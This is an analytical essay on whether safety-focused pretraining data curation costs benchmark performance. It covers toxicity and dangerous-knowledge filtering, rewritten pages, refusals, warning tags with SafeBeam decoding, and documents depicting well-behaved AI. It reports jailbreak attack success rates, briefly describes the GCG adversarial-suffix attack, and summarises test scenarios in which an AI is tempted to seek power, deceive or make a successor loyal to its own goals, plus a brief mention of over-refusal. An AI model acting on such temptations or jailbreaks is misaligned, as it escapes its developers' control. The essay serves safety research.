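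Having less training data is unlikely to be the main reason toxicity filtering hurt performance, given the results of Longpre and colleagues, though they suggest it may be the cause. They list the same number of training steps for every model, enough for about 185 billion tokens. C4 has roughly that many, so the models trained on filtered data presumably saw some pages two or three times instead of seeing less text overall. The quality filter that kept only 46 percent of the data must have caused the most repetition, yet the model trained on that data still beat the unfiltered one.

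Among filters that kept about three quarters of the data, removing low-quality text raised the score by 1.2 percent, while removing toxic text lowered it by 2.0 percent and removing the highest-quality text lowered it by 3.1 percent. By this measure, the toxic documents were closer in value to the best text than to the worst. The experiment did not include a model trained on a random three quarters of C4, which would show how much of the 2.0 percent drop comes from having less text.

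The team also trained models on the Pile, leaving out one source at a time, and repeated the same question-answering tests. Leaving out academic papers, 13 percent of the data, raised the average score by 0.2 percent, and leaving out code and mathematics, 19 percent, lowered it by 0.1 percent. Leaving out books, only 7 percent of the data, lowered it by 2.7 percent, as much as the strictest toxicity filter did on C4. Leaving out books also reduced toxic output by 6.2 percent. The kind of text a developer removes can therefore affect the score much more than the amount, and the books that contribute to toxic output also contribute a good deal to the score.

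Removing the least toxic 8 percent of documents, those with scores below 0.06, raised the benchmark score by 1.7 percent. This is the hardest result to reconcile with claim (b), that removing harmful text should raise scores because that text is poor. Such inoffensive text may well include many product descriptions and standard notices, but Longpre and colleagues don't report what these documents were.

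### How far to trust the differences

Each row in the table comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be noise. Longpre and colleagues list two sets of safety results for the model trained on unfiltered C4, one to compare with the toxicity filters and one with the quality filters. On one test of recognising offensive posts, the scores are 91.2 and 93.1, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. These models should be the same, so a gap of nearly two points is a reason to doubt any single change of 1 or 2 percent.

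The trend across the toxicity filters is more convincing than the result from any one filter. The score falls with each stricter filter, from +0.2 to −2.7 percent. If filtering made no difference, the five runs would have only a 1 in 120 chance of coming out in that order. The quality filters don't show such a steady trend, but all four raised the score.

The rise in toxic output after quality filtering is uncertain. It is between 7 and 11 percent when measured against one set of results for unfiltered C4, but between about 3 and 6 percent against the other. Removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic output, which a simple link between quality and toxicity can't explain. The safest conclusion is that quality filtering didn't make these models less toxic. The toxicity filters had much larger effects, cutting toxic output by up to half, and these effects would remain with either baseline.

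The average also combines different effects. The strictest toxicity filter lowered scores by 4.4 percent on questions from the web and 3.8 percent on questions based on Wikipedia, but by only 1.3 percent on common sense and 0.3 percent on academic questions. At the milder cut-off of 0.9, the common-sense score rose by 2.9 percent while the Wikipedia score fell by 2.2 percent. That model also produced 9 percent less toxic output, which meets the safety condition, so a researcher who tested only common sense could have reported a negative tax.

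Toxicity filtering also made models worse at recognising toxic text after fine-tuning for the task. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this skill, which is useful for moderating online forums. The average score on four such tests fell by 0.7 percent with the mildest filter and 5.2 percent with the strictest. On the hardest test, a set of hateful posts written to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The model trained without the least toxic text did best on all four tests. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise this skill during pretraining and reduce toxic output by other methods, such as tuning the model afterwards.

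### What happens when the filters are combined

Longpre and colleagues didn't test a corpus that had passed through both kinds of filter, although most developers would use both. The mildest quality filter raised the score by 2.5 percent, and the toxicity filter with a cut-off of 0.5 lowered it by 2.0 percent. If the effects simply combine, a rough estimate is that a model trained with both filters would score about 0.5 percent higher than one trained on unfiltered data and produce about 30 percent less toxic output.

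This model would have a negative tax compared with one trained on unfiltered C4. But, as with the hypothetical laboratory's model, the gain would come entirely from the quality filter, and the toxicity filter would still have reduced performance by 2 percent.

### A toxicity filter that raised scores

Soldaini and colleagues found the opposite while building Dolma. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on up to 150 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, with and without a harm filter. The filter used their two classifiers, trained on labelled online comments, to remove individual sentences and keep the rest of the page.

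The models trained on filtered text did better on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday scene. The team also plotted results for five other benchmarks, which cover school science, common sense about physical objects and the resolution of ambiguous pronouns. The stricter filter "generally" led to higher scores than the more lenient one, so there may have been exceptions. The team published training curves instead of a table of final scores, so it is hard to estimate T or to judge whether the gain exceeds the difference between seeds.

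The stricter filter's advantage is weak evidence about harmful text because its cut-off, 0.0004, was very low. The lenient filter's cut-off was 0.4, so the two differ only in how they treat sentences scoring between those values. These sentences make up at least a fifth of the text, and the classifiers rated all of them as more likely harmless than harmful. Most sentences scored close to 0 or 1, so a cut-off of 0.0004 divides the large group of plainly harmless sentences.

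It is unclear how a sentence that scores 0.0002 differs from one that scores 0.002. Because the classifiers were trained on online comments, the higher-scoring sentence may just sound more like a comment. If so, the stricter filter removes more chatty text than formal prose, much as a quality filter would. The extra gain would then be an example of claim (b) and only a side effect of trying to remove harm. Comparing the stricter filter with a quality filter that removes the same amount of text would test this explanation.

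Soldaini and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text from many sources, including forums known for hate speech. But these experiments didn't test what the models write when prompted, so they don't establish a safety gain. The filtered models very likely produce less toxic text, given what the other two teams found.

The Dolma team chose the lenient filter to keep the corpus large enough, but they had processed only 25 of the 97 available Common Crawl snapshots. They planned to start from more text and filter more strictly in later versions. Using the stricter filter without shrinking the corpus would have required them to download and clean more pages, which is a development tax in Leike's terms.

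### Why the results disagree

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Welbl and colleagues | Longpre and colleagues | Soldaini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | C4 without pages containing listed obscenities | C4 with those pages | Common Crawl after language filtering and deduplication |
| Unit removed | Document | Document | Sentence |
| Classifier | Perspective | Perspective | Two small classifiers of hate and sexual content |
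| Share removed | 15 to 78% | 2 to 39% | 5.5 to 34.9% |
| Tests | Loss and LAMBADA | Question answering after fine-tuning | Multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning |
| Effect of a stricter filter | Lower scores | Lower scores | Generally higher scores |

The share of text removed can't explain the disagreement. The strict Dolma filter removed about a third of the text and raised scores, while Longpre and colleagues' two strictest filters removed 24 and 39 percent and lowered them.

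Fine-tuning is also an unlikely explanation, because it gives every model the same extra training, which should usually make the models more alike and hide some of the damage from filtering. Welbl and colleagues measured the loss of their models without fine-tuning and still found that filtering raised it. Longpre and colleagues expect that their findings would largely hold for models tested by prompting alone, though they didn't check.

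Benchmark choice probably explains part of the difference. The Dolma benchmarks mostly cover common sense and school science, where Longpre and colleagues also found small effects and sometimes gains. Their largest losses were on factual questions from Wikipedia and the web, which the six Dolma benchmarks hardly test. If Soldaini and colleagues had included a trivia test, the filtered models might have looked worse. But benchmarks alone can't explain why stricter filtering helped in one experiment, since the strictest filter on C4 slightly lowered the common-sense and academic scores too.

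The supply of text may also matter. The Dolma web pool has more than two trillion tokens, so a filter that removed a third of it would still leave far more text than a model trained on 150 billion tokens needs. On C4, a filtered corpus could fill the training budget only by repeating pages. The results for the quality filters suggest that this repetition did little harm, though it may have turned a very small gain into a small loss. But repetition can't easily explain the 3 percent difference between toxicity and quality filters that kept about the same amount of data.

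Removing sentences should discard less harmless text than removing documents. If a long news report quotes one racist remark, a document filter may discard the entire report, while a sentence filter discards only the quotation. Document filtering can be wasteful: the obscenity list removed 21 percent of the documents in the version of C4 used by Longpre and colleagues, each for containing at least one listed word, and reduced toxic output by 26 percent. The Perspective filter with a cut-off of 0.5 removed slightly more data, 24 percent, but reduced toxic output by 35 percent. None of the three teams tried both sentence and document filtering, so their results don't show how much the choice between them matters.

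How clean the starting text was seems the most likely main reason for the different results. Welbl and colleagues started with the cleanest corpus and found the largest drop, with their LAMBADA score falling 12 percent after they removed 43 percent of the documents. Longpre and colleagues started with a corpus that still had its obscene pages, and removing 39 percent of the data lowered their average by 2.7 percent. The Dolma team started with lightly processed web text and found a gain. This pattern is plausible because a toxicity filter applied to a raw crawl removes many pornographic and spam pages, which are mostly poor text. On a cleaned corpus, the same filter has to remove news, fiction and ordinary conversation to cut the same share of the text. However, three experiments with different tests are weak evidence for a trend, and LAMBADA may be unusually sensitive to the loss of fiction.

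One result from Dolma seems to count against this explanation. Soldaini and colleagues found a "positive compounding effect" on HellaSwag when they added filters one after another, starting with quality rules, followed by the harm filter and the removal of repeated paragraphs. The harm filter seems to have helped even after quality filtering. But their quality rules mostly concern form, so a pornographic story in complete sentences would pass them, and the harm filter would still have some poor text to remove. A classifier trained to recognise educational text would probably have removed most of that text first.

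A laboratory could separate these explanations by training eight models. Four would train on filtered corpora, made by removing harmful text from a raw crawl and a well-cleaned corpus, by sentence and by document, with the same classifier. Each would have a control trained on the same source corpus with an equal amount of text removed at random. All eight would train on the same number of tokens, from pools large enough to avoid repetition. Adding factual questions to the Dolma benchmarks would show whether any remaining gains depend on the choice of test. Judging differences of 1 percent would also require several seeds for each model, which multiplies the number of runs.

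### Filters for dangerous knowledge

More recent filters target text that could help someone build a weapon, whatever its tone. This includes scientific papers and technical manuals, which are often well written and informative. There is little reason to expect that removing them would improve a model's general ability, so a developer can reasonably hope only that the filter removes too little text to affect it.

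In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They found no degradation in unrelated capabilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance in web search results.

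Anthropic ran a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Its researchers trained a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models on a corpus without it. On a test of dangerous knowledge, filtering reduced the model's accuracy advantage over random guessing by 33 percent. The researchers report that filtering preserved useful capabilities. Both teams therefore make claim (a), no measurable loss, and neither claims that filtering improved general ability.

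*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares filtering out whole documents with filtering out only the relevant tokens, a kind of comparison the toxicity experiments lack. It uses medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to other abilities. This supports the idea that the Dolma team limited such damage by removing single sentences, although a filter for medical facts may behave differently from one for insults. Limiting the damage can reduce the alignment tax to zero at best.

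The filters also became more effective as the models grew. For the largest models, Rathi and Radford estimate that token filtering slowed learning of the medical material as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have. This is encouraging for safety, but it doesn't show that filtering does less damage to other abilities in larger models.

The phrase "unrelated capabilities" excludes losses in neighbouring fields, which are an important part of the possible harm. A filter that removes knowledge of dangerous pathogens may also remove some ordinary virology, and the score on a general benchmark with a few biology questions among thousands would barely change. A developer who wants to claim that such a filter does not reduce useful capabilities should therefore report scores for the neighbouring fields separately, with an upper limit on the loss in each.

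## Adding rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons

Removing a harmful page also removes any useful facts it contains. To keep the facts, a developer can have a language model rewrite the page instead. Maini and colleagues based much of their safety pretraining on this idea. One of their models was safer than its comparison model and scored slightly better on benchmarks, so it nominally has a negative alignment tax.

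### From harmful pages to safety data

The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models using the published recipe for SmolLM2, a small open model. The corpus combined educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, programming questions from StackOverflow, web pages about mathematics, and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and articles. The comparison model trained on this corpus, which was filtered for quality but not curated for safety. The paper calls this model "raw data", but its score already includes the benefit of quality filtering.

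The two classifiers first graded pages from 0 (safe) to 5. The scale is strict, so a page can get a 1 for the word "damn" or a casual mention of a stressful topic, and a 2 for a passing reference to politics or religion. Grade 3 covers stereotypes, suggestive content and brief mentions of weapons. Grade 4 covers strong profanity, conspiracy theories and detailed references to crime, and grade 5 hate speech, threats and instructions for illegal acts.

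Language models can also make strange grading mistakes. One small model the team tried gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3, with "illegal activity" as the reason. The team chose a larger model for the real grading, but some of the pages that went on to the next step were probably just as harmless.

The rephrasing step used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite the pages graded 1 to 3. The team's early prompts were for a summary with a disclaimer, but the results left out important details. A better prompt was for a script that a teacher could read aloud to young students. The script had to keep every idea, explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive, and contain no sentence that would be harmful out of context. The team wrote twelve prompts in different styles, including a podcast, a textbook chapter and a conversation between two friends.

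In the paper's example, the original is a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with a three-sentence caption followed by image counts and an invitation to join the discussion. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it is connected to racism. The rewriting also removed the page's menu text, so it improved the prose as well as making it safer. The better prose alone may be enough to raise benchmark scores.

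The team instead used a language model to turn each page graded 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains why, and offers an alternative where there is one. To vary the text, the team replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. The 8-billion-parameter model then turned these dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson, in the style of an educational website.

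In the last treatment, the team tagged each harmful passage by inserting a warning token at random positions, amounting to 5 percent of the passage's length. They never put the token in safe text. A model trained on this text learns to predict the warning when the surrounding text is harmful. Unlike rewriting, tagging leaves the harmful text in the corpus. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used a related method, training much smaller models on text labelled with scores for human preferences. More recently, *Beyond Safe Data* replaced the warning token with short written reflections on whether the preceding text is safe.

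Tags also make it possible to steer the finished model. The team's decoding method, SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations of a text. At each step it calculates how likely the warning token is to come next in each candidate and discards the half where that token is most likely. From the rest, it keeps the candidates to which the model assigns the highest probability.

### Benchmark scores

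Maini and colleagues tested four models on nine benchmarks. The table shows the average score and the six benchmarks whose scores changed most. Each column after the first adds to or replaces the training text used for the previous column.

| Benchmark | Raw data | Safest pages only (grade 0) | With rewritten pages | With refusals and moral lessons as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 42.8% | 42.7% | 43.5% | 42.9% |
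| Winogrande | 57.5% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 60.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.8% | 20.2% | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.1% | 46.4% | 46.9% | 45.8% |
| PIQA | 77.2% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| TriviaQA | 35.2% | 34.6% | 33.0% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 4.7% |

Measured against the raw-data model, T is +0.1 with only the safest pages, −0.7 when rewritten pages are added, and −0.1 when refusals and moral lessons are added as well.

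The loss from training only on the safest pages is surprisingly small for such a strict filter. The toxicity filters that DeepMind and Longpre's team applied to C4 did more damage, probably in part because educational pages contain less of the fiction and casual conversation that those filters removed. The mathematics pages and programming questions probably lost little text as well.

More than half of the 0.7-point average gain from rewriting comes from a 3.7-point rise on Winogrande, where a model has to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The CommonsenseQA score rose by 2.1 points, but only from just below the 20 percent expected from guessing to just above it. The paper lists one score per model with no measure of the variation between seeds, so the 0.7-point gain could be noise.

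The largest loss from rewriting was on TriviaQA, which is odd for a method designed to preserve facts. The model trained only on the safest pages scored 34.6 percent, and adding the rewritten pages lowered the score to 33.0. Training only on the safest pages had lost just 0.6 points on this test, although Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe pages risks a significant loss of factual coverage. Rewriting may replace specific facts with general explanations. For example, the opening of the rewritten Duluth page omits both the city and the year, and the answers to trivia questions are usually names and dates. The extra explanations also use up tokens that could have gone to other pages.

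Adding refusals and moral lessons lowered the average from 43.5 to 42.9 percent, a positive tax of 0.6 points relative to the model with rewritten pages only. GSM8K fell the most, from 7.7 to 4.7 percent. This result counts against claim (c), that safety content itself teaches a model something useful, although a single comparison can't refute it. Refusals and moral lessons contain the most explicit reasoning about harm in the corpus, so under claim (c) they should have raised scores.

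Maini and colleagues make only claim (a). They describe the models with safety data as performing "comparably" to the one trained on raw data, and they don't present the 0.7 points as a benefit of safety. We can't credit the gain to the safety content, because the experiment has no model trained on harmless pages rewritten in the same way. Someone looking for a negative tax could easily read the number as evidence of one, since the model with rewritten pages has a T below zero and, as the next table shows, also complied with fewer harmful requests.

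### Attack success rates

All the models received the same basic post-training on a mixture of ordinary conversations and safety examples. The team then trained them on arithmetic problems from GSM8K before measuring attack success rates. The harmful requests came from four public collections: HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and the questions from the Trojan Detection Challenge competition.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Average benchmark score |
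|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% | Not reported |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With tags and SafeBeam as well | About 8% | Not reported |

Until the arithmetic training, the post-trained models all seemed similarly safe, with rates that the paper describes as near zero. But it also says the arithmetic training nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which would put the earlier rate at about 10 percent. The standard base model had continued 44 percent of the harmful texts and the safety-pretrained one 11 percent, a difference that post-training hid but did not remove.

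Training only on the safest pages gave a T slightly above zero and made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This result need not conflict with the earlier finding that toxicity filters reduce toxic output. Those experiments measured whether a model produces insults or obscenities, either unprompted or after a given opening, while this one measured whether it helps with harmful requests. A model could easily become more polite and also more willing to help with such requests.

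Rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with the safest-pages model, refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and moral lessons by another 5.1. By these numbers, moral lessons brought the smallest gain, though the paper says they brought the largest. The rate was lowest with moral lessons only because the team added them last. Since each treatment was added to the earlier ones, the experiment doesn't show how well moral lessons would work alone, or whether more refusals would have lowered the rate as much.

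The final step, to about 8 percent, combined tagged pretraining data with some tagged examples in post-training and the use of SafeBeam to choose the model's answers. To check whether the pretraining tags mattered, the team trained another model with tags in post-training only. Its rate after arithmetic training was about 30 percent, so learning the warning token during pretraining helped.

SafeBeam ran with ten candidates instead of the one used in ordinary sampling, so the model needs roughly ten times the computing for each token of its answer, not counting the check for the warning token. Benchmark averages leave out this extra computing, which is an alignment tax of at least 900 percent in Leike's unit. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can also switch SafeBeam off.

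One sentence in the abstract of the April 2025 preprint claims both a fall in attack success rate from 38.8 to 8.4 percent and no performance degradation, but the two claims describe different models. The 8.4 percent figure is for the tagged model, which was trained on harmful passages with a warning token scattered through them. The preprint's benchmark table does not include that model, which might well score differently from the others because of this training. The lowest attack success rate among the models in the table is 20.0 percent.

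The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version repeats the figures of 38.8 and 8.4 percent, but changes the claim of no degradation on "standard LLM safety benchmarks" to no degradation on "general tasks". The earlier wording was presumably a slip, since the preprint's table contains capability benchmarks.

The paper's strongest result therefore comes from the model trained with all the safety text but no tags, which cut the attack success rate almost in half with a T of −0.1. This is good evidence for a low tax, though a single run can't rule out a loss of about a point. It is more useful to a developer than the 0.7-point gain from rewriting alone, which came with a much smaller improvement in safety.

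The team also checked for needless refusals with 300 harmless requests that sound alarming, and concluded that safety pretraining didn't reduce helpfulness. But the preprint's introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

### Starting the treatment earlier or later

Sam and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, used these datasets and the same recipe to train four models. Three started on the safety data after 0, 20 and 60 percent of training, and saw only safe pages until then. The fourth trained only on safe pages throughout.

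Their average scores, in the same order, were 37.2, 36.7, 35.6 and 36.1 percent. The team calls earlier treatment "mildly beneficial on average" and credits the model's efficient learning from high-quality synthetic data. This explanation is a version of claim (b), because the gain would come from the quality of the added text rather than its moral content.

Even the averages only partly fit the team's conclusion. The model that received the safety data after 60 percent of training has the lowest score, half a point below the model trained only on safe pages. If earlier were always better, the model that never received the safety data should score lowest. Adding the data late may have reduced capability, or the runs may differ by chance. Each run used 32 high-end graphics processors for six to seven days, so repeating all four would be expensive.

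Starting earlier also means training on more safety data. The first three models trained on the mixture with safety data for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens, and their benchmark scores fall in the same order. The amount and the timing of the safety data explain that order equally well. Sam and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer, so timing must matter too. This is a reasonable argument about safety, but it doesn't apply to the three models' benchmark scores, which did rise with the amount. A fairer test of timing would give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only when they appear in training.

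The larger obstacle to finding a negative tax is that the table has no model trained on text without safety curation. The table is still useful to a developer who has already decided to train only on safe pages, for whom adding rewritten pages and refusals early seems worthwhile.

The earlier paper's results can't reliably fill this gap, because the two papers used different sets of benchmarks. In the earlier paper, the model trained on the safest pages scored only 0.1 points below the raw-data model. If that were also true here, the earliest start would beat raw data by about 1.0 point. But when Maini and colleagues directly compared raw data with the full set of rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, used from the start of training, the full set's advantage was only 0.1 points, a tenth of that estimate.

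The TriviaQA results give reason to doubt the larger gain. The score more than doubled in Sam and colleagues' comparison, but it fell from 34.6 to 33.3 percent in the earlier paper, which made what should be almost the same comparison. Models with the same design and nearly the same training text shouldn't differ so much in what they know.

The jump most likely comes from the way the questions were put. Sam and colleagues gave the models no worked examples on TriviaQA. The earlier team's scores near 35 percent suggest that they did give examples, though their paper doesn't specify this. Without examples, only the question itself indicates to a base model that it should give a short answer. A model trained on many conversations and refusals may give short answers more often, even if it has learned no more facts. This makes it less likely that the jump came from facts restored by the rewritten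 pages, as the later table alone would suggest. Testing the same models again with five worked examples would take little compute and would probably show which explanation is right.

The safety results depend on the decoding method. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started receiving safety data 20 or 60 percent of the way through training, and the least safe was the one trained only on safe pages. This agrees with the earlier finding that strict filtering alone is poor protection. After post-training and further training on arithmetic, starting safety data at about 20 percent gave the lowest attack success rate. With SafeBeam, including safety data from the beginning worked best in both tests, presumably because the model had longer to learn where the warning token belongs.

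The team also attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted the attack much better than the other two. With ordinary sampling, the starting time made no noticeable difference. Sam and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that a model benefits from learning general language and facts before training on safety data.

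The model with the best benchmark average was therefore not always the safest. A developer who uses ordinary sampling and wants safety to survive later fine-tuning would start at 20 percent rather than at the beginning. On these figures, that lowers the benchmark average by half a point, but the model still scores 0.6 points higher than the one trained only on safe pages.

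## Adding documents about well-behaved AI

The refusals and moral lessons from Maini and colleagues show a model how to respond to harmful requests. A team led by Geodesic Research tried another kind of safety data, documents about how AI systems behave. A language model learns from its corpus what an "AI assistant" is likely to do, and a lot of text about AI, from science fiction to technical papers on AI safety, describes systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. When a prompt addresses the model as an AI, the model might behave like those systems. The team calls this self-fulfilling misalignment and tested whether text about well-behaved AI has the opposite effect.

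Every model trained on the new documents had a lower benchmark average than the ordinary model, so the measured tax is positive, though *Alignment Pretraining* calls the effect on capabilities "marginal".

### The documents and their effect on conduct

The team used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 test questions based on blog posts, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned action, which fits what the developers intend, and a misaligned one, which is tempting because it would give the AI more power, resources or security. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals.

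Other language models then wrote documents in which an AI faces a similar situation, takes the aligned action and explains why it rejected the alternative. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, lectures, film summaries and other forms. There are about 2,800 for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The team had none written for the 1,503 textbook questions, to see whether the effect would extend to situations the documents don't cover.

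Every model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, an open web corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, the team mixed in aligned documents throughout training, at about 1 percent of all tokens. Two versions that took less compute started from the ordinary pretrained model and used only 500 million tokens of aligned documents, either during midtraining or in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end. The team also trained models on documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action.

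Another arm removed text about AI. Its blocklist dropped any page that named an AI company or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, and any page that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". These pages made up 9.3 percent of the pretraining text, and many dealt with science, software or military matters. The team repeated other pages in their place, which kept the token budget the same.

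The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the prompt told the model to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
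| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Aligned documents at the end only | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |

Adding aligned documents worked much better than removing text about AI, and most of the effect remained after post-training. Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents chose the misaligned action less often after post-training than the ordinary model did, perhaps because early examples of bad conduct make that conduct easier to suppress in post-training.

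The models with aligned documents therefore meet the safety condition for a negative tax, at least on the team's own questions. But the benefit may be narrow. Fictional stories about loyal and kindly AIs reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents modelled on the questions, and the team suggests that those documents' similarity to the questions may be the main reason. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad advice, such as reckless financial tips, starts to behave badly in general.

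### Where the benchmark losses fall

After post-training, the team tested capability on seven benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, ARC Easy has simpler science questions than ARC-Challenge, and PopQA tests factual recall. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, and CUTE tests whether it can work with the letters inside words.

| Benchmark | Ordinary corpus | Text about AI removed | Aligned documents throughout | In midtraining only | At the end only |
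|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53% | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| ARC Easy | 85% | 83% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 35% | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| PIQA | 66% | 65% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| IFEval | 62% | 61% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA | 11% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| CUTE | 33% | 28% | 31% | 32% | 32% |
| Average | 49% | 48% | 45% | 47% | 47% |

Recomputing the averages from the individual scores gives a T of +4.6 points when the documents are added throughout training, +2.1 when they are added only in midtraining, and +1.9 when they are added at the end. The team reports the largest loss as 4 points, presumably because they subtracted the rounded averages.

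The team calls this a "minimal safety tax". That is generous for the model that saw the documents throughout training, which averages 4 points lower than the ordinary model. Its average is about the same as the one the team lists for Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model whose MMLU score they took from Meta's paper. The tax does seem small for the two models that saw the documents late.

More than two thirds of the 4.6-point loss comes from ARC Easy and PIQA, where scores fell by 11 points each. PIQA questions have two answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. The ordinary model beat that by 16 points, and the model trained with the documents throughout beat it by only 5.

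Adding the documents late had little effect on ARC Easy scores but lowered MMLU from 53 to 47 percent. The team writes that MMLU remained "largely consistent", but that is true only of the model trained with the documents throughout. Guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU's four-option questions, so the two models given the documents late lost about a fifth of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. The 6-point gap is far too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions, because MMLU has roughly 14,000 of them.

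On these figures, adding documents at the very end offers the best tradeoff of the three versions. It used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout, lost less than half as much capability, and left the post-trained model just as unlikely to choose the misaligned action. A developer could also apply it to an existing base model.

Removing text about AI gave a T of +1.4, half of which comes from a 5-point drop on CUTE. This loss is modest, given that the filter was crude and discarded almost a tenth of the corpus. But the benchmarks barely test knowledge of AI (machine learning is only one of the 57 subjects in MMLU), and the filtered model presumably knows much less about AI than the unfiltered one. It would probably be a worse assistant for a programmer working on machine learning or an official trying to understand the risks of AI.

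### Documents about badly behaved AI also lowered scores

If learning about good conduct reduced the models' capability, documents about misconduct should have done less damage. The team's appendix has the scores to check this, and it also covers models trained on aligned documents after the filter had removed other text about AI. The table shows the loss in average score, recomputed from the individual benchmark scores. Rounding can shift each figure by a few tenths of a point.

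| When the team added the documents | Aligned documents, compared with the ordinary model | Misaligned documents, compared with the ordinary model | Aligned documents on the filtered corpus, compared with the filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| In midtraining only | 2.1 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| At the end only | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Misaligned documents throughout training lowered the average by 3.3 points, so most of the 4.6-point loss probably has little to do with good conduct. PIQA scores were nearly the same with either kind of document. When the documents ran throughout training, the scores were 55 percent with aligned documents and 54 percent with misaligned ones. Both scores were 58 percent when the documents were added in midtraining only, and 63 percent when they were added at the end. Something about adding these documents to this corpus seems to have lowered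 PIQA scores, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

This suggests that a better mix could avoid much of the loss while still teaching the model how to behave. A developer who adds the same documents would still see the model lose the same points.

MMLU follows a different pattern. Misaligned documents added late left the score at 52 or 53 percent, while aligned documents lowered it to 47 percent. The drop was not consistent, since the same kind of aligned documents left the score at 52 percent on the filtered corpus. A simple explanation that fits all of these results is hard to find.

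The −0.6 in the last column is nominally a negative alignment tax. The model that also saw aligned documents in midtraining scored slightly higher than the filtered model and, after post-training, chose the misaligned action 13 percent of the time instead of 28. The team doesn't claim a negative tax and has little reason to, because the gain is close to the rounding error, comes from one run per arm, and depends on using the filtered model as the baseline. Compared with the ordinary model, T is +0.9.

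### Testing the team's explanations

The team offers three possible reasons for the losses. One is that DCLM's developers had tuned the corpus on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding almost any other text would move it away from the best mix for those tests. The scores partly support this explanation. With aligned documents throughout, these four benchmarks fell by an average of 7 points and the other three by 1. But the blocklist, which changed far more of the corpus than the documents did, lowered the same four by less than a point on average. Adding aligned documents to the filtered corpus also did not hurt ARC Easy or PIQA scores, though GSM8K fell from 35 to 24 percent.

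A direct test would add the same number of documents on a neutral subject, such as gardening, written by the same language models in the same forms. If scores fell by the same amount, the cause would be the synthetic text or the disruption of the original corpus. Repeating the experiment on a corpus that nobody had tuned on these benchmarks would separate those two causes.

Another possible cause is the order of the training text. The ordinary model's pretraining run came from the *Deep Ignorance* project, and adding documents throughout required a new run with the text in a different order. The team could measure the effect of order by reshuffling the ordinary corpus and training on it again. But the two models trained on the documents late started from the same pretrained model as the one they were compared with, so a different order in pretraining can't explain their losses.

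The last explanation is chance, since the team trained each model with only one seed. The matching PIQA scores count against this, at least for that benchmark, although chance could affect runs with the same seed or data order in the same way. The team didn't repeat the runs because each one takes about 20,000 hours of processor time and costs around $35,000.

Repeating only the cheapest version would cost much less. Adding documents at the end takes 1 billion tokens of training, and the main part of post-training takes about 4 billion. Together that is around 1 percent of the tokens in a full run, so each repeat should cost hundreds of dollars. Half of the runs should use a final stage with ordinary text only. The existing comparison model had no such stage, so the extra training may itself have changed the scores.

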